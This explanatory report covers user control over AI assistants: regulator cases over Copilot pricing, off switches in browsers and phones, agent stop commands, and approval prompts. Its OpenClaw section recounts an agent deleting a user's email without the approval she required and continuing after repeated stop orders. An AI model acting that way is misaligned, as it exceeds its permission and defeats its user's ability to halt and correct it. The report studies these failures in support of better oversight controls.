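Microsoft won a consumer-law case in the same court in 2026, *Peters v Microsoft Corporation*, but the case was unrelated to Copilot. Carolino (2026) reports in *Federal Court denies Australian Consumer Law claims against Microsoft* that a man sued over three alleged statements in emails about a browser-security concept. The court dismissed his claim because he had no reasonable prospect of proving that Microsoft had misled him.

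### The British and Italian investigations

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its own investigation on July 27, 2026, and announced it two days later. According to its case page, *Microsoft* (2026), the CMA is investigating whether Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited's communications before renewal misled customers about their options and the difference in cost. The CMA planned to gather evidence until December and give an update by the end of the year. It has made no finding and warns readers not to assume that Microsoft broke the law. Microsoft said it was reviewing the CMA's concerns, according to Subscription Insider's *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Price Changes*.

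British subscribers received Copilot from January 2025 at no extra cost until their current term ended. Microsoft then moved them to the higher price unless they cancelled or chose another plan. An annual Personal plan costs £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 as Classic, the version without it, according to *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026). The free months let people try Copilot before paying for it. But because the price rose months after Copilot appeared, subscribers who ignored it at first could easily have missed that they were now paying more for it.

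The British case may be harder to prove than the Australian one, because Microsoft publicly named the Classic plans on the day the worldwide change began. The possible penalty is also uncertain. *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes new powers to fine a company up to 10 percent of its global turnover. *CMA launches consumer protection investigation into Microsoft 365 subscriptions*, by the law firm TLT, says only that the CMA "may" be able to use them here. The case page refers to Part 8 of the Enterprise Act 2002, an older law under which the CMA must ask a court for an order.

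The Italian Competition Authority (2026) had announced an investigation a month earlier, on June 26. It suspects that Microsoft gave customers the information in fragments and moved them to a more expensive plan by default. It is also considering whether this was an "aggressive practice", which unduly restricts consumers' freedom of choice. That goes somewhat further than the Australian and British cases, which focus on whether Microsoft misled people.

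### Sneaking and obstruction

Leaving the Classic plan out of the emails counts as sneaking. Microsoft admits the omission, so this part of the classification does not depend on the ACCC proving its case. Maddocks noted in November 2025 that Australian law did not prohibit dark patterns as such, so to prove the omission was unlawful, the ACCC has to show that Microsoft misled people.

The route to the plan without Copilot was a form of obstruction. Subscribers could accept Copilot by doing nothing, but refusing it took at least four steps: opening the subscriptions page, choosing "Manage", choosing "Cancel subscription" and picking Classic. Leaving Amazon Prime took more steps, but refusing Copilot was harder than the step count suggests, because a subscriber who wanted to keep Word had to press a button that appeared to give it up, along with online storage that might hold years of files.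 Gina Cass-Gottlieb, the chair of the ACCC, called cancelling "a decision many would not make lightly".

Amazon also put cheaper plans in its cancellation process, where they slowed down people who wanted to leave. Microsoft offered its Classic plan in the same place, where people who wanted to stay had no reason to look. A tester who measured only how long it took to cancel would have found the Amazon problem but might have counted the Classic offer as helpful.

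A defect is unlikely, because Microsoft created the Classic plan, decided where to show it, and earned more from everyone who didn't find it. Whether this was commercial friction or deception depends on how a reader would understand the emails. If they were simply price notices with a link to account settings, hiding the plan was friction, but if they presented cancelling as the only alternative, Microsoft misdescribed the choice while knowing it had created another option. The wording Microsoft admits makes the second reading more plausible, but the ACCC still has to prove what the company knew and intended.

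### Refusing the plan and turning off the assistant

Subscribers who stayed on the new plan could still turn Copilot off, though this did not lower the price. The control is a checkbox called "Enable Copilot", which Microsoft began introducing in January 2025, some months after Australians started receiving the assistant. According to a Microsoft help page, each app has its own checkbox, which affects only that app on that device. A person who uses Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote on two Windows computers must therefore clear eight checkboxes and restart each app afterwards. Removing the Copilot icon from the toolbar does not turn the assistant off.

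The help page lists no such control for the phone and web versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Microsoft instead suggests a privacy setting that also turns off text predictions, suggested email replies and automatic image descriptions. This resembles the 2023 ChatGPT switch. On another page, Microsoft says users cannot turn off Copilot features in Designer, Notepad or Paint at all.

In Outlook, by contrast, turning Copilot off applies to every device where the user has Outlook with the same account. The separate checkboxes elsewhere have poor persistence, because a choice made on one computer does not carry over to the next. Microsoft can evidently build a setting that applies across devices, so the separate checkboxes are probably a matter of priorities and not a technical necessity.

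None of the three regulators has challenged these controls. Their cases are about price and disclosure. In *ACCC sues Microsoft Australia over allegations it misled 2.7 million Microsoft 365*, Rasdien quotes Cass-Gottlieb as saying the ACCC "does not take issue" with new services or higher prices. The ACCC objects that customers could not make an informed choice, so it would apparently accept bundling an assistant into a subscription if the company told customers about the plan without it.

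The alleged harm is also financial, unlike the harm from an agent that a user cannot stop. An unwanted Copilot subscription costs an Australian household A$40 or A$50 a year, which Microsoft can refund. No regulator claims that Copilot edited a document or sent an email against anyone's wishes. Microsoft could settle all three cases by paying refunds and listing every plan in its renewal emails, without removing any of the eight checkboxes that customers have to clear.

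## Turning off assistants built into browsers, phones and messaging apps

Microsoft 365 subscribers have to turn off Copilot separately in each app, but Firefox users can block all of the browser's own generative AI features with one switch. Most other built-in assistants are more like Microsoft 365 in this respect. Companies change these controls so often that any comparison should include the date it was made.

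The step counts below start from an open settings screen and include the final click or tap. The Firefox steps come from Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls*, and the steps for Gemini, Google's assistant, come from Google's Android help page. Microsoft's help page for its Edge browser doesn't give a complete set of steps, so the Edge count follows Pureinfotech's *How to disable every AI feature on Microsoft Edge for Windows 11*. The Windows steps come from Morgan's *How to remove AI from your life*, a guide from Which?, the British consumer group.

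| Product | As of | Does one control cover everything? | Steps | What remains afterwards | Does the setting persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox on a computer | June 2026 | Yes, for Firefox's own generative AI | 2 | Older machine learning, AI on websites, extensions that use outside AI services | Mozilla promises that it does, and that it will cover future features |
| Edge on Windows 11 | August 2026 | No, there are five switches on three settings pages | 8 | The installed components, and a separate setting for what Copilot may read | Unconfirmed |
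| Gemini on Android | June 2026 | No | 5 to remove it as the default assistant, more to delete the app | Gemini in Messages, Chrome, Gmail and Docs | Unconfirmed |
| Copilot in Windows 11 | October 2026 | No | 5 to uninstall the app | Copilot in Edge and Office, and Recall if the user turned it on | Unconfirmed |
| Meta AI in WhatsApp | April 2025 | No off control | None available | The whole assistant | Does not apply |

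The WhatsApp entry is the oldest and the least certain. When Meta AI reached European users in April 2025, the BBC reported that they could not remove it from the app, although WhatsApp called it "entirely optional". Users didn't have to talk to the assistant, but that is different from being able to turn it off. Morgan still named WhatsApp among the places where people encounter AI in October 2026, but that doesn't show whether Meta has since added a way to turn the assistant off.

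### Why Mozilla built a single switch

In November 2025 the technology writer Anil Dash (2025) urged Mozilla to give Firefox a button that shuts off all AI features. Dash conceded that only "a tiny percentage" of people wanted one. Anthony Enzor-DeMeo became Mozilla's chief executive soon afterwards and talked in interviews about bringing AI into the browser. Many users were angry, although the features were optional and Enzor-DeMeo had said so.

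Enzor-DeMeo (2026), in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, says the backlash was deserved and the off switch was one of the new chief executive's first decisions. Mozilla rushed to release the switch partly because of the complaints. Enzor-DeMeo also admits growing annoyed at "seeing AI pop up everywhere".

On February 2, 2026, Mozilla announced a switch that turns off Firefox's AI features, and it released the switch with Firefox 148 on February 24. *AI controls are coming to Firefox* lists five features the switch covered at launch: page translation, descriptions for images in PDFs, suggested tab groups, summaries of links, and a sidebar for chatbots such as Claude or ChatGPT. Users open "AI controls" in the settings and turn on "Block AI enhancements". Firefox then hides the features, stops advertising them in pop-ups, and deletes any AI models it had downloaded to the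 computer.

Each feature also has its own menu with three settings. "Available" means the user can see and use the feature, "Enabled" means the user has opted in, and "Blocked" means it is gone. A user can therefore block everything and then bring back only translation. Once a user has blocked everything, any feature that Mozilla adds later also stays blocked until the user allows it. The phone versions of Firefox have a similar switch, according to iDownloadBlog's *How to turn off AI features in Firefox on iOS and computer*.

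Firefox's switch doesn't affect older machine learning that ranks or classifies things, and it can't remove an AI summary from a search engine's results page. Extensions lose access to AI that Firefox provides but can still call outside services. Users will therefore still encounter some AI while browsing, mostly from companies other than Mozilla. Mozilla lists these exclusions beside the instructions, so they are easier to find than the gap in Google's Web & App Activity switch.

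Firefox's most ambitious assistant, Smart Window, can compare open tabs and draw on browsing history. Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice* describes it as "completely optional and opt-in". According to Mozilla's *AI on your terms*, it was still in beta in early September 2026 and available only in the United States and Canada. Mozilla has not yet depended on an assistant for revenue, so it is unclear whether it would keep one opt-in if it did.

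### What the one percent means

Enzor-DeMeo writes that "almost nobody used" the switch. In the months after its launch, about 1 percent of Firefox users turned AI off completely and 3 percent turned off specific features. People more often blocked features that seemed close to generative AI, and most found translation useful.

The obvious explanation for the low figure is that few people want an off control. Firefox is a good test of this because it doesn't obstruct users. Its switch takes two clicks from the settings screen and has a clear label, and Mozilla publicised it. If only 1 percent of people use a control this easy, a company could argue that it has better things to build.

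Enzor-DeMeo doesn't explain how Mozilla counted, or whether the 3 percent includes the 1 percent. Firefox users can stop sending usage data, so if Mozilla relied on that data, it missed people who are probably keener than average to block AI. Many users may never have heard of the switch, and others had little reason to use it because they could ignore the chatbot sidebar. The result would be harder to interpret in a product that showed its assistant to everyone.

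Enzor-DeMeo prefers the interpretation that being able to turn AI off matters even to people who leave it on. The essay cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults used AI chatbots, while 59 percent were not confident that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The survey shows that people can use AI while distrusting its makers, but not that an unused switch reassures them. To show that, Mozilla would need to compare people who know about the switch with people who don't, and see whether the first group trusts Firefox more or stays with it longer.

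A narrower version of this reading holds without such evidence. The share of people who use a control shows how common the need is, but not how much it matters to each of them. A lawyer who must keep client documents away from outside AI services may need the switch every working day, even if nobody else in the office uses it. One percent of a hundred million users is also a million people.

The figures support the first reading only in terms of numbers, and only for one browser with mostly optional features. They are a weak reason to leave out the switch, because a provider loses little by making refusal easy if so few people refuse. Dash recommended the button while expecting hardly anyone to press it.

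### Edge after Copilot Mode

Microsoft took a different course with Edge when it introduced Copilot Mode in July 2025. The mode rebuilt the new tab page around the Copilot assistant and let it work across open tabs. Microsoft called the mode "fully opt-in" and let users return to the classic browser in the settings. According to *Enable or Disable Copilot Mode in Microsoft Edge on Windows 11*, the mode later added Journeys, which groups past browsing into projects, and Browse with Copilot, an agent that navigates websites to complete tasks. Microsoft also tested a menu switch that let people leave the mode without opening the settings, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Edge Is Giving Users an Easy Way*.

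On May 13, 2026, Microsoft retired Copilot Mode in Edge and built its features into the ordinary browser. In *New updates to Edge across desktop and mobile* (2026), Microsoft said the change made it "simpler to shape how you browse". Jungco (2026) noted in *Microsoft Retires 'Copilot Mode' as Edge Gets Built-In AI Tools* that users no longer had to enable a separate mode. However, they also lost the single switch that had turned the mode off.

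By August, Pureinfotech's instructions involved five switches. Three are on the "Copilot and AI" page: the toolbar button, the Copilot new tab page, and a permission for a feature called Cowork to "take actions on your behalf". Browse with Copilot has a separate page, and the switch for the writing assistant is under "Languages". The instructions omit at least two other settings. Microsoft describes one that stops Copilot from using the current page, open tabs and browsing history in its answers, and *Enable or Disable Writing Assistance Blue Dot Hint on Blinking Cursor* (2026) describes a switch for the blue dot that offers writing help at the cursor.

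Copilot Mode's single switch turned off both the new tab page and the browsing agent. Each now has its own switch on its own page, which is a small step backwards. The change is smaller than going from one switch to five, because Copilot Mode never covered the toolbar button or the writing assistant. Microsoft at first limited the agent to subscribers of its Premium plan in the United States, and users can choose among three permission levels for it, Light, Balanced and Strict, according to Geek Rewind.

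Microsoft repeated in its May announcement that Copilot reads tabs and history "with your permission". According to its help page, Copilot in Edge either asks for permission when first opened or only informs the user, depending on the region. Users who are only informed have to find the setting and turn it off, which is weaker permission than most readers of the announcement would expect.

The easiest Copilot control to find in Edge only changes whether the Copilot icon is visible. After complaints about the icon, Microsoft added a "Hide Copilot" option to its right-click menu. The option opens the icon's visibility setting, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Edge Will Soon Let You Hide Copilot Icon from Toolbar*. A user who hides the icon could reasonably believe that Copilot is off, but the browsing agent and the writing assistant have separate settings. For a lasting block, Guiding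 Tech's *How to Disable All Copilot AI Features in Microsoft Edge* directs readers to the Windows registry, a database of system settings that most people have never opened.

### A switch with an unclear scope

In October 2026 Microsoft began testing another switch in Canary, the edition of Edge that gets experimental features first. Brink (2026), in *Enable or Disable On-device Generative AI models in Microsoft Edge*, found it on the "Copilot and AI" page, labeled "On-device AI". It applies to Edge 158 and later and is off by default. The standard edition was still at version 156 on October 30, according to *Latest Microsoft Edge released for Windows*, so most users did not have the switch yet.

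The switch controls AI models that run on the user's own computer. Brink quotes its wording as saying that features that rely on those models "might not work" when it is off, so users have to guess which features these are. Vivek (2026), in *Microsoft may finally let you turn off some of Edge's AI*, raised the same doubt about what the switch disables. Copilot's chat normally runs on Microsoft's servers, so the switch presumably does not affect it. It is also unclear whether turning the switch off deletes models already on the computer, as Firefox does, or only stops Edge from using them.

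The term "On-device AI" is accurate, though a hurried reader could take it to mean all the AI on the device. The feature is experimental, and Microsoft could still publish a list of what it affects. Until it does, whether the wording is a dark pattern remains undetermined.

### Gemini without Google Assistant

Android splits the controls for Gemini across several settings. One stops the power button from opening Gemini, another stops the phone from responding to "Hey Google", and a third keeps Gemini off the lock screen. To have no assistant at all, users go through "Apps", "Default apps" and two further menus, then choose "None". Google warns that deleting the Gemini app doesn't automatically remove Gemini as the default assistant, though most people would probably assume it does. On some phones, depending on how the app was installed, users can disable it but not delete it, according to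 BGR's *How To Disable Gemini On Your Android Phone*.

These steps leave Gemini running in Google Messages, Chrome and Workspace apps such as Gmail and Docs, which have their own controls. Another setting, "Keep activity", covers stored conversations. Even with it off, Google saves chats for 72 hours to respond to users and keep Gemini safe, according to a Google notice quoted by Which?. Proton, which sells competing privacy products, objects that an update in July 2025 kept Gemini connected to other apps without consent. Its guide identifies another switch that stops Gemini from interacting with those apps.

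For a long time, Android users who disliked Gemini could go back to Google Assistant, the older and simpler voice assistant, with a few taps in the Gemini app. In August 2026, Google emailed users that it would start removing Assistant from phones on September 4 and that after several weeks they could no longer switch back, as Sharma (2026) reported in *Google finally reveals exactly when your Android phone will lose Google Assistant*. By late September the option was disappearing, and Simons (2026), in *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*, could not find it on three phones. A workaround restored Assistant, according to Bhatia (2026) in *Not ready to give up Google Assistant?*, but it is of little use to ordinary users.

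Users can still refuse Gemini by choosing "None" or a rival assistant, but Google has removed the most convenient alternative. Someone who only wants to set a timer by voice must now accept Gemini, find another company's app or do without. Google gave a month's notice and described the change plainly, so the change was not deceptive. Companies also retire old products for ordinary reasons, such as the cost of maintaining two assistants.

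Windows 11 users can uninstall the Copilot app like any other program, but that doesn't remove Copilot from Edge or Office. Recall, which saves searchable snapshots of what the user does, is also separate from the app. It exists only on certain newer PCs and stays off unless the owner accepts it during setup, though Morgan thinks it is easy to agree without realising what it does. Turning Recall off stops new snapshots, but the user must also delete the old ones.

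### Do settings turn themselves back on?

Many people believe that updates turn assistants back on after users have turned them off. The Windows Club warns that Edge updates may "at times" re-enable AI features, but cites neither a test nor a statement from Microsoft. No company or published test has confirmed the claim for any of the five products. There is also little evidence against it. Mozilla promises that preferences "stay in place across updates", but an outsider would have to install several updates to check this.

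Complaints in forums often describe something other than a dark pattern. In *I've tried all the advice on here* (2025), a Windows user had turned off Copilot in Word but still saw it in searches. The Word setting may have worked as intended, since it didn't apply to search. In *Can't disable Copilot in Microsoft Edge*, a Linux user could not find the menu that most guides mention. Someone replied that those guides were for Windows, and that Copilot did not work on Linux anyway. Microsoft gains nothing from showing an icon that doesn't open anything, so this looks like a defect.

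A Firefox user made a similar complaint in *Searching "Block AI enhancements" or "AI controls" doesn't give any options* and suspected that Mozilla's instructions were wrong. The linked instructions were for Firefox 147, one version before the switch existed.

New features can also look like a reset. Suppose someone turns off all five Edge switches in August and sees a new AI button in November. Edge may have kept every choice but added a feature with its own switch, already on, so the user has to refuse again. Firefox's rule that future features stay blocked prevents this, but a promise to preserve existing settings would not. Vargas (2026), in *Every app on my phone has decided I need AI*, complains that apps can't remember when a user has said no. Such repeated invitations are nagging even if every feature stays off.

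### Drift in both directions

Microsoft and Google most clearly reduced users' control by ending Copilot Mode's single switch and removing Google Assistant, respectively. Neither company hid its change. Both changes made the AI assistant the normal way to use the product, so users who object now have to do more to avoid it or have fewer alternatives.

Companies have made at least as many changes that reduce obstruction, several of them after complaints. Mozilla built its switch after a backlash. Microsoft let people hide the Copilot icon, and in June 2026 it dropped an AI search of browsing history that users had called "creepy", according to Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft just pulled the plug on Edge's creepy AI history search*. These cases suggest that companies fix visible annoyances first, since people rarely complain about a setting they don't know exists.

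In November 2026, Microsoft released a browser extension that turns off AI answers and chat in Bing, its search engine. Microsoft acknowledged that users want to choose whether AI is involved in a search, but installing the extension also makes Bing the browser's default search engine, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft admits people don't want AI in search*. This doesn't affect people who already use Bing for everything, but those who prefer Google and visit Bing occasionally have to give Microsoft more searches to get the off control, which is a mild form of forced action. They can instead avoid AI answers without the extension by adding "-ai" to the end of every query.

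Counting these changes can't establish an overall trend, because journalists cover launches, removals and controversies but seldom report that a switch has moved one menu deeper. Measuring a trend reliably would require the same tester to repeat the same steps on the same products every few months. For now, the evidence supports only the claim that companies make AI easier to turn off when enough users object, and may make it harder again when they redesign the product around the assistant.

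## Stopping an agent during a task

Switches like Firefox's control whether an assistant can run at all. They are little help when an agent is already doing the wrong thing and the user needs to stop it within seconds. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, faced this problem in February 2026, when she had only her phone with her.

### Three minutes in Summer Yue's inbox

Yue was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini. OpenClaw is a popular open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. While it was archiving old email from some of her accounts, she asked it to check one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Tom's Hardware reported that she added "don't action until I tell you to".

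The same routine had worked for weeks on what Yue called her toy inbox. Her real inbox was far bigger, and its size triggered compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the agent software replaces the older part with a summary. In a post reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), Yue explained that her instruction was lost during compaction. The agent still had the task of clearing the inbox but no longer had the condition attached to it.

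Yue's screenshots show the agent posting its commands into the chat as it ran them. A note in one command read "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", except for messages on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one with the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

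Yue then ran to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb" and killed the processes there. The stop latency (the time between her first order and the agent's last action) was therefore more than a minute, though the screenshots don't show when the agent stopped. Afterwards she told the agent that it had deleted emails without her approval. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes the agent's answer: "I violated it. You're right to be upset." The agent also promised that this would not happen again, but that promise was only model output and on its own could not constrain the agent any more than Yue's original instruction had.

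It is unclear how many emails Yue lost. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated entry in a monitor of news reports, puts the number in the hundreds. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails. Her posts describe deletion in progress but give no total. If the commands moved messages to the trash, as the notes suggest, she may have been able to restore them. Nearly everything known about the incident comes from her posts and screenshots.

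### Requests to the model and commands to the software

Agent software can handle a message sent during a task in two ways. It can pass the message to the model as more text, which the model processes at its next turn and may or may not act on. Or it can recognise the message as a command and end the run itself, without involving the model. Only the second is a stop control, since a message passed to the model is just a request, however emphatic its wording.

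A request to stop works only if it reaches the model in time and the model interprets it correctly and acts on it. An enforced stop doesn't depend on the model's response, but it may leave a file half written or a form half submitted, and it can't handle a condition such as "finish this email and then stop". There are good reasons to offer both, as long as the user can tell them apart.

OpenClaw already had both in February. The OpenClaw code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows the earlier list of stop commands, which it replaced. A user could send "/stop" or one of six single words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". The software ignored capitalization and surrounding spaces but otherwise required an exact match. None of Yue's three orders was on the list. A bare "stop" would have worked, but "stop!" would have failed because of the exclamation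 mark.

This explanation assumes that Yue was running a version with that list, which she has not confirmed, but it fits the screenshots well. She sent three orders that any person would have understood, and the software had no rule for treating any of them as a command to stop.

Another OpenClaw setting lets users choose how it handles ordinary messages that arrive during a task. Until late April 2026, the default appears to have been a mode called "collect", which holds these messages and delivers them together once the run has ended. If Yue had left that default in place, her orders were waiting in a queue, unread by the model, while the agent deleted her email.

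The OECD entry says that the agent "ignored her commands", which suggests that the model read them and carried on, but the screenshots don't show whether it did. If it did, that was a failure of corrigibility. If the messages were still in the queue, the model had no chance to obey or disobey them, and it might have stopped at once had it seen them. That would make the incident a real case of the problem in the invented train booking.

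Yue's approval rule had a similar weakness. It was a sentence in the conversation, and the software had no enforced approval prompt to check for her permission before each deletion. The rule and her orders to stop therefore both relied on the model having the right text in its context.

### What OpenClaw changed

Yue posted about the incident on February 23. OpenClaw's developers released version 2026.2.24 on February 25 (OpenClaw, 2026), and the first item in its release notes is a longer list of stop phrases. The code change added fourteen phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", which match two of Yue's three orders word for word. It also made the software ignore punctuation at the end of a message, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!".

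The developers did not at first accept Yue's other order, "do not do that", as a stop command. One of the automatic tests in the code change specified that it should *not* count. By the time of the release they had reversed this and added stop words in languages including Spanish, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic. The release notes don't mention Yue, but it is hard to believe that anyone came up with those three phrases independently.

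The list has since changed again. OpenClaw's current help page, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, includes "halt" but no longer includes "wait", one of the original six words. "Wait" may have caused too many accidental stops, because people say it in ordinary conversation. Someone who learned the old list could still type "wait" in an emergency.

OpenClaw still requires the whole message to match a phrase on the list. The list doesn't include "Stop deleting my emails", though that may be the most natural thing to type in Yue's situation. Matching the whole message keeps the agent from abandoning its task when a user writes something like "stop the newsletter from going to my work address". A longer list will catch more of the messages frightened users send, but not all of them.

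A stop button avoids the guesswork. OpenClaw also had one in February, but it was in the product's own control panel, and Yue was using a messaging app. OpenClaw's developers don't design other companies' messaging apps, which limits what they can offer there, but they could have the agent begin every long task with a line such as "Send /stop to end this".

The handling of ordinary messages has improved more. The default mode is now "steer", which passes a message to the model during a run. OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes the modes, and the table compares them with a stop command.

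| What the user sends during a task | The step already running | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary message in "steer" mode, the default | Finishes | The model reads the message and decides what to do |
| An ordinary message in "followup" or "collect" mode | Finishes | The run continues to its end before the model reads the message |
| An ordinary message in "interrupt" mode | Ends with the run | A new run starts with the message |
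| "/stop" or a phrase on the list | Ends with the run | OpenClaw clears queued follow-ups and stops any sub-agents, the helpers that the agent has started |

Steering can still be too slow for an emergency. If the agent has lined up several steps to run one after another, OpenClaw can finish the current step and skip the rest. If the agent has launched them all in parallel, they all run before the model reads the user's message, even if they are twenty deletions the user is trying to stop.

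OpenClaw's *Steering queue* warns that a request to stop in ordinary language "does not confirm that the active turn stopped", while a stop command takes a separate path and reports the result. The developers draw the right distinction and state it openly, but on a long technical page that few people will have read before they need it.

A stop command does not end processes the agent has started in the background, such as a long-running script. According to the help page, users should ask the agent to kill these, so they must make another request of the model to finish stopping the work.

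Coding agents that run in a terminal, a text window for typing commands, are simpler to stop because the software can respond directly to a keypress, but a keypress may not stop everything. GitHub describes Ctrl+C as a "hard stop" for its coding agent, also called Copilot, and Esc as a gentler alternative. Esc may only dismiss a permission request or clear the queue of waiting prompts while the current operation continues. In Claude Code, Ctrl+C cancels what the agent is generating, but Anthropic lists a different shortcut for killing sub-agents that run in the background, which the user must press twice within three seconds. None of these shortcuts would have helped Yue, who was away from her keyboard.

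### What thirty products document

OpenClaw is only one product, and people know about its stop phrases because a prominent user had trouble with it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of such controls. It covers thirty widely used agents as they stood on December 31, 2025. Twelve are chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five operate a browser or a device, and thirteen are enterprise platforms on which businesses build agents to automate their work.

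Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidate products. They kept those that could carry out most of a task independently, act on the outside world and handle general work with little setup. Each product also had to have substantial public interest or come from a large or otherwise significant developer. Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields of information per product, including one on emergency stops. Each researcher covered one category of fields for every product, so that the same person judged the same question throughout. A second researcher reviewed every entry, and they settled 37 disagreements out of 1,350 entries by discussion. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the results, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

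Twenty of the thirty products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four had none, even though their agents work autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx, and the workflow automation tool n8n. The other six were in neither group. On some enterprise platforms, users could stop an agent only by stopping every agent or withdrawing the whole deployment.

A stop control that halts every agent at once can discourage people from using it. Suppose a company has ten agents on one platform, and the one that handles invoices starts sending them to the wrong customers. If the only control stops all ten, the manager has to weigh the misdirected invoices against the work of the nine agents that are working properly, and may spend a while trying to fix the problem first. ChatGPT users faced a similar tradeoff in 2023, when a single switch controlled both chat history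 and the use of their chats for training.

With enterprise agents, it is also unclear who would notice a problem. Staufer and colleagues name six platforms where an event such as a new email can start an agent without human involvement. Two of them, IBM's watsonx and n8n, are also among the products without a documented stop. Yue saw the commands scrolling past on her phone, but an agent started by an event may have no one watching it. Ten of the thirty products show a detailed trace of the agent's actions and another six show a summary of its reasoning, but for many enterprise agents the researchers could not tell from public information whether anyone can monitor an individual run.

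The researchers write that two of the five browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and the agent from a company called Browser Use, offer "no means for user involvement during execution". In the next sentence they make the milder claim that users "cannot easily intervene or steer" until the agent finishes. A person who can't redirect an agent may still be able to end its task, so this finding is weaker evidence about stop controls than it first appears. The count is also slightly inconsistent with the project's website, AI Agent Index, which lists Browser Use under enterprise agents. By that classification, only one of the five browser agents has the problem.

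The main limitation is that Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents. They opened accounts and looked at demonstrations where they could, but they did not test how any agent behaved. They found no documented stop button for the four products, but any of these products could have one that its documentation doesn't mention. The companies may also have added or documented stop controls since December 2025, so the finding is not a reliable guide to what those products offer now.

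The opposite error, passing a product whose stop control fails in practice, is more worrying. OpenClaw became well known too late to be included in the Index, but its documentation in February 2026 described a "/stop" command and a stop button. A researcher using the same method would have correctly counted it as having a stop mechanism. The twenty products that passed may include others whose stop control works as documented but fails a user who needs to stop the agent quickly.

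Testing can find problems that documents don't reveal. A July 2026 study tested six open-source agent frameworks and found that stop and approval controls failed in each of the six, though rarely during ordinary tasks.

### Does it matter that nobody meant it?

The short list of stop phrases was almost certainly a defect. OpenClaw is open source, and its developers had nothing obvious to gain from a run that its owner couldn't end. They had also described the stop commands accurately, and they changed the list within two days of Yue's post.

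The gaps in the Index are harder to classify. A company that charges by usage earns slightly more when a customer can't end a run, so commercial friction is conceivable. But Staufer and colleagues report nothing about motives, and a company is also likely to lose business customers if they can't halt its agent. No decision comparable to Microsoft's choice of where to show its Classic plan has come to light here. Most likely, the companies either left the control out or didn't document it.

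Whether a stop command fails by design or by defect makes no difference to a user in the middle of a task. The agent would have deleted Yue's emails just as quickly if someone had shortened the list on purpose. A defect is worse in one respect, because people don't expect it. Most customers half expect a company to make cancelling a subscription tedious, but very few would expect OpenClaw to keep running after they send it "STOP OPENCLAW".

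The cause matters more afterwards, because it affects how soon the problem is fixed. Amazon gained from its slow cancellation process and kept it for years. No one at OpenClaw had a sales target that depended on the list of six words, so the developers could fix it once someone with a large audience complained. An ordinary user with the same complaint might have waited longer.

Some people blamed Yue. A commenter asked whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails or had made a rookie mistake, and she answered "Rookie mistake tbh", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She said she had become overconfident after the weeks with the toy inbox. The criticism has some merit, because she had given an agent the power to delete her real email and relied on one sentence to restrain it, and the stop commands were in the documentation.

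Her job made the story popular, and Fortune (2026) called her the most talked-about person at Meta for a day. But expertise in alignment doesn't include knowing one product's list of stop words, so the incident was less ironic than the headlines suggested. People need a stop control when something has already gone wrong, quite possibly through their own mistake, and it has to work for those who haven't studied the manual.

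People also rarely test this control in advance. A user could do so in a few minutes by starting a long, harmless task, walking away from the computer and trying to stop the task from a phone. Hardly anyone has a reason to do that while the agent is working well, and Yue had less reason than most after weeks of good results on a toy inbox.

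## Approval prompts in coding and browser agents

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two widely used coding agents, can enforce in software the kind of approval rule that Summer Yue typed into a chat. The program shows an approval prompt before certain actions and can't run them until the user agrees. A user who reads the prompt can prevent a mistake instead of rushing to stop it. Many people stop reading the prompts, though, and both companies now offer a second AI model to review actions instead.

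### What the prompts show

An example from Anthropic shows Claude Code's approval prompt for running a project's tests. The prompt includes a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command and four answers. The user can approve once, approve and stop further prompts for that command, approve and switch to auto mode, or refuse. In auto mode, a separate model called the classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

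In Claude Code, "Don't ask again" lasts longer for some actions than for others. If the user chooses it for a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), Claude Code saves a rule to a settings file, and the permission covers every future session in that project. Permission to edit files ends with the session. Claude Code leaves out the options for lasting permission when the prompt can't show everything they would allow.

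Codex asks for approval less often because it runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can edit the project's files but can't use the network. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex asks when the agent needs to go outside those limits, for instance to edit a file elsewhere on the computer.

A browser agent's prompts are mostly about websites. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes: manual approval, automatic approval and no approval. In manual mode, the newer side panel shows a prompt before each action, and the user can allow the action, deny it or allow everything on that website. The older side panel first shows a plan listing the sites Claude will visit, and the user approves the whole plan.

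Permission for a whole website can cover both reading messages and sending them. Claude still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization. Anthropic is unclear about whether these exceptions apply in the no-approval mode. It writes that Claude doesn't pause to ask in that mode, but also lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode.

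### One answer to grant, a search to withdraw

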